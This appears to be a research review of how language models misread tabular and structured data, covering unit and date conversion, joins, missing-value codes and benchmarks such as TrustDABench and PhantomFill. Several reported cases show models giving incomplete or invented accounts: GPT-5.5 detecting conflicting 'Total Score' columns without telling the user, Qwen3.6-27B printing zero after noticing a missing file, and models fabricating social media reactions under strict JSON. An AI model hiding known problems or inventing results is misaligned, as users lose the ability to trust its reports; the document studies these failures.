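| Nested to flat device log | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Renaming metrics to a standard | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Missing optional fields | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| List to single value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All kinds of mismatch combined | 0.56 | 0.61 |

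The models had almost no trouble with the fields themselves. The overlap between the fields they produced and the expected ones had an F1 of at least 0.98 for every model. Individual values were right 95% of the time with direct conversion and 97% with generated converters, but one wrong value spoils a message. The scores by model, with the cost of all runs, were:

| Model | Direct conversion | Generated converter | Cost |
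|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.83 | $2.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | $6.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $4.85 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.73 | 0.73 | $0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 0.70 | 0.87 | $0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | $0.18 |

In the sensor scenario, about half of the attempts failed at a simple conversion. Larsen and Moghaddam report that GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Grok scored 0.00, while the older GPT-4o and Grok without reasoning scored 1.00 with direct conversion. They suggest that long reasoning introduces errors into simple calculations.

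Their other results make this explanation doubtful. The same two reasoning models scored 1.00 in the combined scenario, which includes every type of mismatch, so they can presumably convert units. GPT-5-nano also reasons before it answers, and the averages imply that it got the sensor scenario right at least once. An average of 0.56 corresponds to 10 correct outputs out of 18. GPT-4o and Grok without reasoning account for six of them, leaving four for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano, which had three attempts each. GPT-5 can't have failed every time either, because adding safeguards lowered its score with generated converters by 0.33.

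The hand-made reference answer could explain the pattern. Two models matched it on every direct attempt, so it is probably not simply wrong, but it might be only one of several defensible answers. If the sensor read 21.37°C, for example, the exact conversion of 70.466°F would fail against a reference rounded to 70.5, because the two differ by more than 0.01. A field other than temperature could also have caused the failure. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that the reference answers may contain human error. They have published their test materials, so comparing the rejected outputs with the reference would settle the question.

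The metric-renaming scenario supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o and both versions of Grok always got it right, while the three GPT-5 models almost never did. Reasoning can't be the cause of the failures, because one of the successful models also reasons. The GPT-5 models may use a different naming convention from the reference answer. Each model made three attempts at one sample message, so a score of 0.00 can result from the same disputed choice repeated three times.

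### Safeguards that don't check the unit

SAGAI-MID has three layers of safeguards. The first checks that the output has the required fields and types and that the model's stated confidence is high enough. If the output fails this check, the system asks the model for three mappings and takes a majority vote on which fields belong together. If the vote also fails, the system applies a fixed set of rules, including formulas for common units.

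In the tests, these layers made little difference. They raised GPT-5.2's score by 0.33 in both the sensor scenario with direct conversion and the metrics scenario with generated converters, and lowered GPT-5's score by 0.33 in the sensor scenario. Each setting had three attempts, so a change of 0.33 is one attempt and could easily be chance.

The design is unlikely to have much effect on unit errors. If a model copies 18.5 into `temp_f` without converting it, the output has a number in the right field, so it passes the first layer unless the model reported low confidence. The rules contain the correct formula for Fahrenheit, but they run only after the earlier layers have failed. The vote is on pairs of fields, so even when it takes place, it doesn't compare converted values.

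The last layer always produces an output. Larsen and Moghaddam defend this by arguing that "a failed transformation is worse than a best-effort one". That is reasonable for a weather display, but for invoices or medical doses failure is usually better, because someone will notice a failed message and may not notice a wrong amount.

### Which method to prefer

Larsen and Moghaddam recommend generated converters for regular use, which averaged 0.83 in their study against 0.77 for direct conversion. The best model in Falcão and colleagues' study did better with direct conversion in three of four tasks. These results are consistent given what each task required. Generated converters did clearly better where the model would otherwise have had to do long arithmetic, as with acres or seconds since 1970. Where a capable model only had to copy and rearrange values, direct conversion did as well or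 better. The sensor scenario is an exception, but its reference answer is in doubt.

A model can convert values directly or write a program to do it, but neither method helps it find out what the unit is. If it wrongly assumes that amounts are in dollars, the program will do the arithmetic correctly but apply that assumption to every record. A person can at least read the line with the conversion factor, correct it and run the program again. When the model converts values directly, there is no such line to inspect, and the errors can differ from record to record.

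Reusing converters adds a risk when contexts change. SAGAI-MID stores each converter under a fingerprint of the two schemas and reuses it whenever the same pair appears. If a supplier switched from marks to euros but kept its field names, the fingerprint would stay the same and the old converter would keep running. A sample record can also leave out a context that the converter needs to handle. In the invented databases of Goh and colleagues, a model that saw only a record in dollars would have no basis for writing the branch that multiplies yen amounts by 1,000.

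### Converting twice or not at all

When a model and a program share the work, each may leave a conversion to the other, or both may do it. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) reports this problem from automating a public collection of physics results. Dark matter experiments publish upper limits on how strongly a hypothetical particle interacts with ordinary matter. Most of these limits appear as curves in a figure. The vertical axis may show the interaction strength *g*, its square, its inverse or something else, but the collection needs one standard quantity.

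In Yuan and Ramanathan's fixed pipeline, a model read the curve and a program converted it. One paper plotted the square of *g*. Sometimes both the model and the program took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Yuan and Ramanathan report that either mistake made correct readings wrong by a factor of about 100 million.

If the axis plots *g*² and reads 10⁻¹⁶, then *g* is 10⁻⁸. Skipping the square root gives 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small by a factor of 10⁸, and taking it twice gives 10⁻⁴, which is too large by a factor of 10⁴. At any point on a curve, skipping the root is off by twice as many orders of magnitude as taking it twice, so the figure of eight orders of magnitude can't describe both mistakes.

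The remedy was to have the model return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity on the axis. The program then converted the values once, using a reviewed list of formulas. With this method, the extracted curve for that paper typically came within about 10% of the reference. The model sometimes converted the values anyway, so the program also checked whether their size was plausible for the named quantity. In one case this check prevented an error of six orders of magnitude. If a paper used a quantity that was not on the list, the system sent it to a person, which happened for 20 of 329 papers.

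Yuan and Ramanathan also tested an agent that chose its own steps, wrote its own conversion code and checked the result against the paper. It did better overall than the fixed sequence, which left every conversion to reviewed code. With Claude Fable 5 as the model, 79.4% of the agent's curves were within a factor of two of the reference at 90% or more of the points, compared with 43.3% for the fixed sequence. For one paper, the fixed sequence gave the equation for converting a decay rate but didn't convert the values, while the agent did. The two systems differ in many other ways, including how they read figures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversion. The scoring also converts each curve and its reference with the same list of formulas, so it would miss a wrong constant factor applied to both.

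Models can also make mistakes when converting large-number words. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models questions about Japanese business documents. They report that models often wrote "760 million yen" where the correct amount was 7.6 billion, but they don't say how often. Japanese counts large sums in units of 100 million, so 7.6 billion yen is 76 such units, and a misplaced digit when converting to millions would produce this error. As with the lakh and crore amounts in the Gujarat accounts, the wrong figure is still a believable sum for a company.

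The same test marked an answer of "500 MB" as wrong because the question had asked for gigabytes. That answer is much less dangerous than the yen error because it includes its unit, so anyone who needs gigabytes can convert it. Siegel and colleagues call a number with its unit attached a semantic value.

### Dates with two readings

An MIT Sloan lecture illustrates the ambiguity of dates with "02-01-03". An American would read it as 1 February 2003, a British reader as 2 January 2003, and someone who puts the year first as 3 January 2002. The separator does not show the order, since Disclosure used slashes for American dates and OANDA, the exchange-rate service in the same lecture, used them for European dates.

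Measurements of how language models handle such dates are hard to find. The nearest result is the date scenario in SAGAI-MID, where direct conversion succeeded in 56% of attempts and generated converters in 95%. But the input used an unambiguous standard format that puts the year first, so the difficulty was arithmetic. In direct conversion, a model has to work out that 14:30 on 23 June 2026, in universal time, is 1,782,225,000 seconds after the start of 1970, whereas a converter can call a standard function.

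How often a date is ambiguous can at least be calculated. If the year is known and only the order of day and month is open, any day after the 12th settles the order. In an ordinary year, 144 of the 365 dates fall on the 12th or earlier. Twelve of them, such as 4 April, read the same either way, which leaves 132 (36%) that would turn into a different day. A longer column usually settles the question for all its rows, provided that they share one format and their dates are spread evenly over the year:

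| Dates the model sees | Chance that none of them settles the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

A date in a single message is much riskier to interpret than a column of dates in a file, because the other dates in the column can show which format it uses. A prompt that shows a model only three sample rows discards evidence from the rest of the column. Even a long column can be ambiguous if its dates are regularly spaced. A list that runs from 01/01/2025 to 01/12/2025 could contain the first day of every month or the first twelve days of January. If the rows are monthly invoices, the wrong reading compresses a year of sales into twelve days.

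The software a generated converter calls also affects whether a mistake becomes visible. A strict date function that expects the month first stops with an error at 13/04/2025, which exposes the wrong assumption. Python's more lenient dateutil library, by default, parses 13/04/2025 as 13 April but 03/04/2025 as 4 March, so a column of European dates comes out partly wrong without an error.

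## Rows, missing values and links between tables

A model that interprets every value correctly can still combine the values wrongly. Before adding up a column or looking something up in another table, it has to assume what one row stands for, which rows record an actual observation, and which columns link the tables. Files rarely state any of this. A wrong assumption seldom stops the program, because software will add up any column of numbers and join any two columns of the same type.

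### What one row stands for

Counting the rows in a sales table gives the number of orders if each row is one order, but a larger, equally plausible number if each row is one product within an order. Adding up a week of the daily stock table described earlier gives a wrong total for the same reason.

*TrustDABench* includes a test of a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, on a ledger of 40 range hood launches. The testers added a record with the same hood model and barcode range as an existing one but a quantity of 25 instead of 43. A barcode range identifies particular units, so the two rows are conflicting records of one launch, and the total is either 1,151 or 1,133. Claude Sonnet 5 added both quantities and reported 1,176 as the definitive total.

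Rows in the same table can also stand for different things. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) had models write database queries about an invented social media site. In one version of the database, a table called `live_content` held both live streams and other live content, and another column distinguished them. Claude's query for the number of clips from each live stream didn't filter on that column and returned about 2,000 rows too many. Gemini's query for who had hosted the most live streams ranked a host with no ID first, with 2,000 streams, because it counted the other content, which has no host. A reader would probably notice the missing ID, but the extra rows in Claude's result look like all the others.

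A query can also cover too few rows. In another version of the database, a model had to report how often consumers viewed each creator's content. It used the table of streamers, who are only some of the creators, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

### Rows that are not observations

Spreadsheets made for people often mix data with subtotals, notes and test entries. In this invented example, the last row is a sum of the others:

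| Branch | Sales |
|---|---|
| Lyon | 40 |
| Lille | 20 |
| Nice | 30 |
| Total | 90 |

A program that treats all four rows as branches reports total sales of 180 instead of 90, and an average of 45 instead of 30. A careful reader might notice that the average is higher than any branch's sales, but the doubled total gives no such clue.

Models can also confuse the data with a summary elsewhere on the sheet. *AIDABench* (2026) describes a task that required one number from an Excel file with several header rows. The model misjudged which row was the header, failed several times to find the correct cell, which contained 800, and then answered with 4,000 from a summary area. *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that had to total the entries for certain employees. It looked for their names in a column that was mostly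 empty in the detailed rows, so it ignored almost all the data and returned totals close to zero. Both are single cases chosen to illustrate a failure, so they don't show how often it happens.

### Blanks and codes for missing values

A blank cell can mean "none" or "not recorded". Suppose a table lists five orders, two with discounts of $10 and $20 and three with the discount left blank. If blank means "not recorded", the average of the known discounts is $15. If it means "none", the average discount is $6. Most software skips blanks when it averages, so it gives $15 either way.

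Some files use a number such as −999 for "not measured". Take 1,000 temperature readings in which the genuine values average 20°C. The average over the whole column depends on how many entries are codes:

| Entries of −999 | Computed average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0°C |
| 1 | 19.0°C |
| 5 | 14.9°C |
| 50 | −31.0°C |

A rare missing-value code is more likely to go unnoticed than a common one, because one or five instances still produce an ordinary-looking temperature, while fifty produce an absurd result that someone will investigate.

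Routine cleaning doesn't necessarily help. A program that converts a column to numbers can turn a text entry such as "TEST" into a blank, which later steps skip. But *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out in its instructions to models that −999 is already a number. It therefore survives the conversion. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of treating a value as a code just because it is negative, large or rare. In a column of bank balances, −999 could be a real overdraft.

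### How models handle damaged tables

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested whether models notice such problems without being told where they are. Twelve data scientists collected 27 real tables, cleaned them and wrote 53 questions about them. The team then wrote programs that damage each table in one of five ways:

| Damage | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing value | The distance of a taxi ride is blank |
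| Bad value | A fare of −1, or an entry such as 9999 or TEST |
| Outlier | A fare of $10,000 for a short ride |
| Inconsistent format | "22 lbs" and "weight = 22" in the same column |
| Logical contradiction | A ride that ends before it starts |

Each program changes at most 10% of the rows and chooses them so that a straightforward calculation gives a wrong answer or none. It also produces a repaired table that gives the correct answer. The model must treat each problem in the one accepted way, either by restoring the value from other cells, such as a body mass index from height and weight, or by leaving out the row.

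The main test used 313 tables of about the same size, and the models could write and run code. A selection of the results, in per cent of answers correct:

| Model | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
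| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

Gu and colleagues highlight a 59% drop for o4-mini from a perfect score on clean tables, but that figure applies only to logical contradictions, the hardest of the five problem types for this model. Across all five types, o4-mini averaged about 62%, a drop of 38 points. These scores are still poor, given that the prompt listed all five problems and told the models to watch for them. Models may do worse in ordinary use, when someone asks a question about a file without giving such a warning.

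When models could run code, they could easily apply a standard routine, such as dropping every incomplete row, without working out what was wrong with the data. This probably explains why o4-mini got 67.6% right when the correct treatment was to drop rows, but only 44.8% when it had to restore a value. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.7% and 31.4%. If a model drops a row whose value it could have recovered, the result still looks normal but is based on slightly too little data.

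The benchmark grades only the final answer. It doesn't record whether a model mentioned the problem, so an unknown number of the wrong answers came with a warning.

The models in the table are now old, and Zhang and colleagues have since tested newer models on the same 313 tables. With code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 59.7% right, GPT-5 Mini 56.9%, Qwen Plus 54.0%, GLM-4.5-Air 41.2% and MiniMax-M2.5 32.6%. These totals include the clean tables, and o4-mini's 2025 results come to about 68% when counted the same way, so a later release date did not guarantee a better score. None of the five is among the leading models of late 2026, whose performance on this test is unknown.

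The order of the rows also affected the results, though it shouldn't. In a separate experiment on 60 of the tables, models only had to list the rows with errors relevant to the question. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all of them in 43.9% of attempts when the rows were at the top of the table and in 60.6% when they were at the bottom. Spreading the faulty rows apart instead of keeping them together lowered the success rate of the three models tested by 8 to 16 points. With code, both effects were smaller and could be due to chance. Models often gave wrong answers even when the faulty cells were marked, so finding the errors is only part of the task.

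### Joins that repeat or lose rows

To combine two tables, a program looks for rows with the same value in a linking column and puts them side by side. This operation is called a *join*. Suppose a shop has two orders, one for 100 dollars and one for 50, so its sales are 150 dollars. A separate table lists three items for order 1 and one item for order 2. Joining the tables by order number gives:

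| order_id | amount | item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | lamp |
| 1 | 100 | bulb |
| 1 | 100 | cable |
| 2 | 50 | chair |

The `amount` column now adds up to 350 dollars. Every row is correct, and so is the addition. The mistake is to treat `amount` as the price of an item. It is the value of the whole order, and the join has repeated it for each item. Order 1's share of sales also rises from 67% to 86%, so customers who buy many small things look more important than they are.

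Adding up the orders before joining avoids the problem. Adding each different amount only once is unreliable. It gives the correct 150 here, but if both orders had been for 100 dollars, it would give 100 instead of 200.

An ordinary join also drops rows that have no match in the other table. If a third order for 30 dollars had no items listed, it would be missing from the joined table. The total would still be 350, while the correct total would be 180.

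*A Decade of Systems for Human Data Interaction* (2025) describes how a join can inflate totals in advertising data. When companies join users to the ads they have seen, each user's figures appear once per ad and are counted repeatedly. In the audit by Yan and colleagues, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, which paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced 25 rows. In another run, a join succeeded but silently lost a year of data. Wrong transformations, the category that would include bad joins, affected 12.4% of the agent's delivered results.

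Official scoring on the BIRD test set removes duplicate rows from both the model's result and the reference before comparing them, so the scores partly hide errors in repeated rows. In *ModularSQL*, Zhou and Lin (2026) rescored 1,532 questions with duplicates included. One system, run with three different open-weight models, lost 5.8 to 6.8 percentage points, in one case falling from 72.9% to 66.5%. An older GPT-4-based system lost 5.2 points. Every score on BIRD's leaderboard follows the official rule, including the best published result listed in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, 81.67%.

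The rescoring catches lists with the wrong number of repeated rows, which give wrong totals if someone adds them up later. The gap doesn't measure how often models report inflated totals themselves, because a query that returns 350 instead of 150 returns a single row, and both ways of scoring mark it wrong. Some repetition is legitimate, for example when two customers have the same name, so Zhou and Lin's repair tool treats repetition as suspicious only when at least 80% of the rows are redundant copies. It would not flag a list of the four amounts above, because only two are copies.

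### Columns that only look alike

The linking column is obvious in the shop's tables, but with files from different organisations, the model has to decide which columns identify the same things. *EcoTable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for large collections of loose files. A small model estimates which tables can be joined, then a language model checks the most promising links and writes code to convert the values so that they match. The system's F1 for finding the correct links was 0.79 on one set of tables and 0.65 on New York City's public data.

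They reviewed 100 errors by hand and sorted them by cause. A *semantic* error misjudges what the data means, a *domain-knowledge* error comes from not knowing a fact about the field, and a *syntax* error makes the code fail. They report the results as percentages for each model:

| Task | Cause of error | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Max | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether columns link | Semantic | 68% | 53% | 45% |
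| | Domain knowledge | 32% | 47% | 55% |
| Converting the values | Semantic | 55% | 70% | 67% |
| | Domain knowledge | 32% | 21% | 25% |
| | Syntax | 13% | 9% | 8% |

These are shares of the errors, so they don't show which model made more errors. Wang and colleagues also don't specify how the 100 cases were divided between models and tasks, and some of the percentages may be based on only a few cases. They conclude that semantic errors are the most frequent, which is true except in DeepSeek's decisions about links. Syntax errors, the only ones certain to stop the program, are a small minority.

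One semantic error is joining a factory's `Internal_Part_Number` to a vendor's `Supplier_Part_Number`. A model may do this because the names are similar and both columns contain values such as "PN-8832". But the numbers come from unrelated systems, and the same number can stand for a bolt in one and a pump in the other. Comparing more values wouldn't necessarily help, because a larger overlap would make the false link look more convincing.

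The correct link between two tables depends on the question as well as the data. In another case, a model had to link a column of company names to a column of vendors. Because Google belongs to Alphabet, the model changed "Google Cloud LLC" to "Alphabet Inc." and linked the two. This would be right for a report on spending by corporate group, but it is wrong for tax filings, because the two companies are separate legal entities and the join mixes their financial records.

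Missing knowledge can also lead a model to reject a link or fail to create one. New York identifies each plot of land by a ten-digit code whose first digit stands for the borough, and a model that doesn't know that 1 means Manhattan can't match the code to a table with borough names. In a more debatable case, a model refused to link the code 541511 to a course called "Computer Programming", and the reviewers counted this as an error. The model may have been right, because 541511 is the official US code for an industry, custom computer programming services, rather than for a course.

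### The same data in ten arrangements

Database designers can store the same facts in different ways, such as putting all accounts in one table with a column for the type, or using separate tables for streamers and subscribers. If a model interpreted the rows and links correctly, its answers would not depend on this choice. Kanchinadam and colleagues tested this by storing their social media data in ten arrangements and asking the same 15 questions about each. They did the same with data from an invented shop. They gave the models the table definitions but none of the data.

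There were no reference answers, so the study reports how often a model gave the same answer for two arrangements. This still limits how accurate the model can have been, because correct answers must agree with each other. If a model answers a question correctly in seven of ten arrangements, at least 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 47%. Agreement of 43.6% therefore implies an average accuracy of at most 68%. The same calculation gives a ceiling for each model:

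| Model | Agreement, social media | Highest possible accuracy, social media | Agreement, shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 91% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 83% | 82.2% |
| ChatGPT | 43.6% | 68% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 60% | 47.4% |

The ceilings hold only if each question has exactly one correct result. Seven of the social media questions ask for a top 50 without a rule for ties, so two correct lists could differ. Another question asks how many clips came from each live stream, and Claude included streams with no clips in one arrangement but left them out in another. Both answers are defensible, but their average counts would differ. The shop questions were more precise and some of the models were newer, which probably explains the higher agreement.

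Some of the disagreement may also be unrelated to the arrangement. For one question, the relevant tables were the same in two arrangements, but DeepSeek wrote a different query for each, and only one was correct. The study did not ask each question twice about the same arrangement, which would have shown how much the answers vary by chance.

Kanchinadam and colleagues conclude that models do better when each kind of thing has its own table. The errors with `live_content` support this, but the results for ChatGPT do not. One of the arrangements ChatGPT handled worst kept all the tables separate, and it did relatively well on several that merged them. Answers to simple counting questions agreed more often than answers to questions that combined several links.

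For the shop data, disagreement fell to about 10% overall when the models also received a description of the things stored, their relationships and the design choices behind the tables. The models still had trouble with a question about which clothes the shop paired with the most accessories. The answer gave "Leather Swimwear" five accessories in one arrangement and four in another.

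## Why the model does not flag its own misreading

Most tests of table reading grade only the answer, but *TrustDABench*, the source of the range hood example, grades whether the model expressed doubt. It took questions about spreadsheets and CSV files that had one clear answer, altered the files or occasionally the question in 19 ways, and gave the resulting 2,340 tasks to eight models.

### The path from question to answer

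The benchmark treats an analysis as a chain of steps, such as finding the file, choosing a column, filtering the rows and calculating. Each step *k* has two requirements. The data must support it, in which case *F*ₖ is 1 and otherwise 0, and the model must be able to carry it out, in which case *R*ₖ is 1 and otherwise 0. The model can reach the correct answer only if

*F*₁*R*₁ × *F*₂*R*₂ × … × *F*ₖ*R*ₖ = 1

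A single missing or contradictory piece of evidence makes the product zero, however well the model handles the other steps.

Seven of the 19 kinds of alteration set at least one *F* to zero by removing something the answer depends on or by adding a contradiction. The model should then decline or ask. The other 12 keep all the evidence and change only its form or surroundings, for example by shuffling rows or splitting one sheet into several, so the model should still find the same correct answer.

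Language models proposed and made the alterations, and another model checked them. Ten experts then voted on whether the resulting tasks were valid, and the designers dropped any task with less than 90% of votes in favor, about 14% of the total. Of the remaining tasks, 1,205 have no supported answer and 1,135 still have one.

On the unanswerable tasks, a response scores 1 if it declines or asks for clarification, gives the right reason and contains no concrete result. It scores 0.5 if it recognises the problem but offers a speculative answer anyway, and 0 in all other cases. The average is the model's refusal score. The last column of this table covers the answerable tasks and gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong after the alteration. All figures are percentages, averaged over the benchmark's two question sets:

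| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No valid refusal | Refusal score | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 68.1 | 24.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.5 | 6.9 | 81.7 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 81.7 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 7.9 | 83.9 | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 86.9 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2 | 2.6 | 91.2 | 7.5 | 37.0 |
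| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 4.7 | 90.7 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7 | 4.6 | 91.6 | 6.0 | 16.8 |

GPT-5.5 had the best refusal score, 24.21%. Counting partial refusals, which still warn the user, it raised a relevant doubt on about 32% of the unanswerable tasks.

Models responded very differently to missing and to contradictory evidence. Across all eight, the refusal score was 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when two pieces of evidence conflicted. The researchers also break down the 3,695 responses without a valid refusal on one of the question sets, which is based on office spreadsheets. Dividing each share by the number of tasks gives the failure rate for each kind of alteration:

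| Alteration | Tasks | No valid refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A needed file is missing | 32 | 65% |
| A needed column is missing | 175 | 72% |
| Needed values are blank | 109 | 78% |
| Evidence for a later step is missing | 60 | 79% |
| Sheet names or higher-level headings are missing | 16 | 95% |
| Two different columns have the same header | 92 | 98% |
| Two records give different values for one fact | 78 | 99% |

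The benchmark counts lost sheet names and headings as missing information, yet models overlooked these losses almost as often as they overlooked contradictions. Only 16 tasks test this, so the 95% figure is rough. The result matters because these tasks come closest to what happens when a converter drops a title row, which keeps all the values but removes the label that explained them.

Some failures in these tables were not silent, because a response also counts as "no valid refusal" if the model declined for the wrong reason, gave up, or returned nothing. Silent unsupported answers made up 74.8% of the failures examined. If that share holds for all 3,695 failures, models silently answered about 61% of the unanswerable tasks in this set.

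On the answerable tasks, extra rows reduced every model's performance the most. These were totals, samples or test entries, each marked in the table as not being an observation. Reorganising a workbook's sheets had the second-largest effect for seven of the eight models. Shuffling rows or columns and replacing a header with a strict synonym had comparatively little effect. Only 15 tasks changed a unit, always with a matching label, so we can learn little about unit errors from the results. The last column of the model table somewhat overstates the effect of the changes, because a model that solves a task once may fail it on a second attempt even if the file is unchanged.

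GPT-5.5 ranked first in refusing but sixth of eight in keeping its correct answers. Readiness to decline is evidently a separate ability from skill with unfamiliar layouts.

### Two columns called "Your Age"

One workbook of staff data had adjacent columns headed "Your Age" and "Years Since Joining". The designers relabelled the second column "Your Age" too, without changing any values. The task was to count the people in each of four age groups.

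Qwen3.7-Max loaded the file with pandas, a Python library for tables. Because pandas gives every column a distinct name, it added ".1" to the second "Your Age". Both columns contained plausible whole numbers mixed with years and free text. The model chose the column without the suffix, wrote a program to clean its entries, and reported 846 people under 30, 1,430 in their thirties, 2,472 in their forties and 1,935 aged 50 or over. Its answer did not indicate that it had chosen between two columns.

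The suffix is not evidence of meaning, because pandas adds it to whichever column comes second. If the columns had been in the opposite order, choosing the one without the suffix would have selected length of service. In this file, however, the column without the suffix was the original age column, so the model's reading was probably right. The benchmark scores the response as a failure because nothing in the altered headers justified the choice. That is a reasonable standard for trust, but it means that some of the failures are correct but unflagged readings rather than silent misreadings.

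GPT-5.5's handling of a similar file is harder to defend. The workbook contained performance scores for 619 outsourced workers, and its designers had given one component score the same header as the total, "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared the two columns and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then used the column without the suffix and reported that 58.48% of the workers were high performers, without warning the user about the conflict. The other column would have given 69.79%.

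Another test used the same workbook with the total score deleted. Gemini averaged the four component scores, called the result the total score, and reported 16.16% high performers. It used an average because the scale for high performance ended at 5, as the component scales did. The true figure must be one of the two percentages above, so Gemini's figure was off by more than 40 percentage points.

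### Limits of the benchmark

The designers broke these tasks on purpose, so a rate of 68% or 92% doesn't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary file. They also removed every clue that could have settled a conflict. In everyday data, a version number or a later timestamp often shows which of two records is valid.

A language model judged the refusals, using the question, the known reason why the task had no answer, and the final response. The ten experts had checked the tasks, but the paper reports no comparable human check of the judge's verdicts, some of which are bound to be debatable. When the designers merged ten monthly staff sheets into one and deleted the month names, GPT-5.5 grouped the staff by the month they were hired and produced a table running from July 2017 to October 2025. The paper rightly presents this as a failure, but the answer stated that the month came from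 the hire date, so an attentive user could have spotted the substitution.

The refusal score also can't detect excessive caution, because the model should refuse every task in this half of the benchmark. A model loses points for needless refusals only on the answerable tasks, where each counts the same as any other missed answer.

The researchers report that warning a model about such problems in the prompt can raise the refusal score significantly, especially for stronger models, but the scores stay low. They give no figures for this. None of the eight models is among the leaders of late 2026, so the benchmark does not show how the newest models behave.

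### Following a route that runs

The researchers attribute the failures to a *path-following bias*, meaning that once a model finds a data-processing method that runs, it tends to keep using that method without checking whether the evidence supports it.

Their statistical support for this is weak. They divide the failures into stages, such as "schema ambiguity detection" and "evidence consistency check", but they assign each stage according to the alteration they had made. The breakdown therefore shows which tasks models failed, but not when in the work they went wrong. The logs of individual cases are better evidence. In one case, Qwen3.6-27B had to count the people who appeared in both files. It noticed that one file was missing and wrote a program that printed zero.

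Other tests have found the same pattern. *ClarEval* (2026), which gives programming agents ambiguous instructions, reports that the most common failure in single-turn exchanges is to assume a likely meaning without saying so. For example, a model might take "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a blank. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes a request for World Bank data that leaves out the year, although the database covers several, and classes the result as "missing parameter blindness".

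*Ambig-DS* (2026) comes closer to testing the explanation. It gives data-science agents tasks with a missing detail and tells them to ask questions either freely or sparingly. Agents told to ask sparingly rarely asked about the wrong thing. They mostly chose a default silently, most often when the missing detail was the metric for success, which nobody needs to have agreed on for a program to run.

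All of this evidence is correlational. In *TrustDABench*, too, models flagged a missing file more often than a duplicate header, and only the missing file is likely to stop a program. But a missing file is also much easier to notice, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the result. A better experiment would keep the problem constant and change only whether the program runs. For example, researchers could replace pandas with a reader that stops with an error when two columns have the same name. If models then asked which column to use, the fact that the program normally runs would be a cause of the silence, and the stricter reader would be a safeguard that is easy to add.

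A model can also stay silent because it never found the problem, which calls for a different remedy. *TrustDABench* counts problems that a model recognised and then overrode separately from silent answers. These cases, abandoned analyses and empty responses make up the remaining quarter of failures. But the GPT-5.5 case shows that a model can find a conflict in its working and leave it out of its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that models that reason at length before answering register internally whether a problem has a solution, but often don't decline when it has none. In such cases, better detection would help little unless the model also reported what it had detected.

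### Required fields with no room for "unknown"

The evidence for a cause is much stronger for output formats, because an experiment can change the format and keep everything else the same. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) did this with 13 models and questions that had no answer. One question asked how people were reacting to a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the input did not include the text of any reply. The models answered in ordinary prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in JSON that required a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a representative quote.

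The percentages of responses that invented a reaction include these:

| Model | Prose | JSON with an "unknown" option | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented something in all 40 attempts with the strict JSON format and in none of the 40 with the other JSON format. The post and the question were identical, so the format caused the change. The strict format did not allow an honest answer, so a model could avoid inventing something only by breaking the format. Haiku broke it every time, and Opus broke it in 39 of 53 attempts. GPT-5.5's 100% rate is therefore best understood as a measure of how reliably it sticks to a requested format.

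Usman presents format as a general cause of invention, but GPT-5.5 is the only one of the 13 models with such a clean reversal. Sonnet invented reactions in nearly all its prose answers too. The nine open-weight models did so in 65% to 100% of theirs, which left little room for a format to raise the rate. Something other than format must explain why these models don't flag their misreadings.

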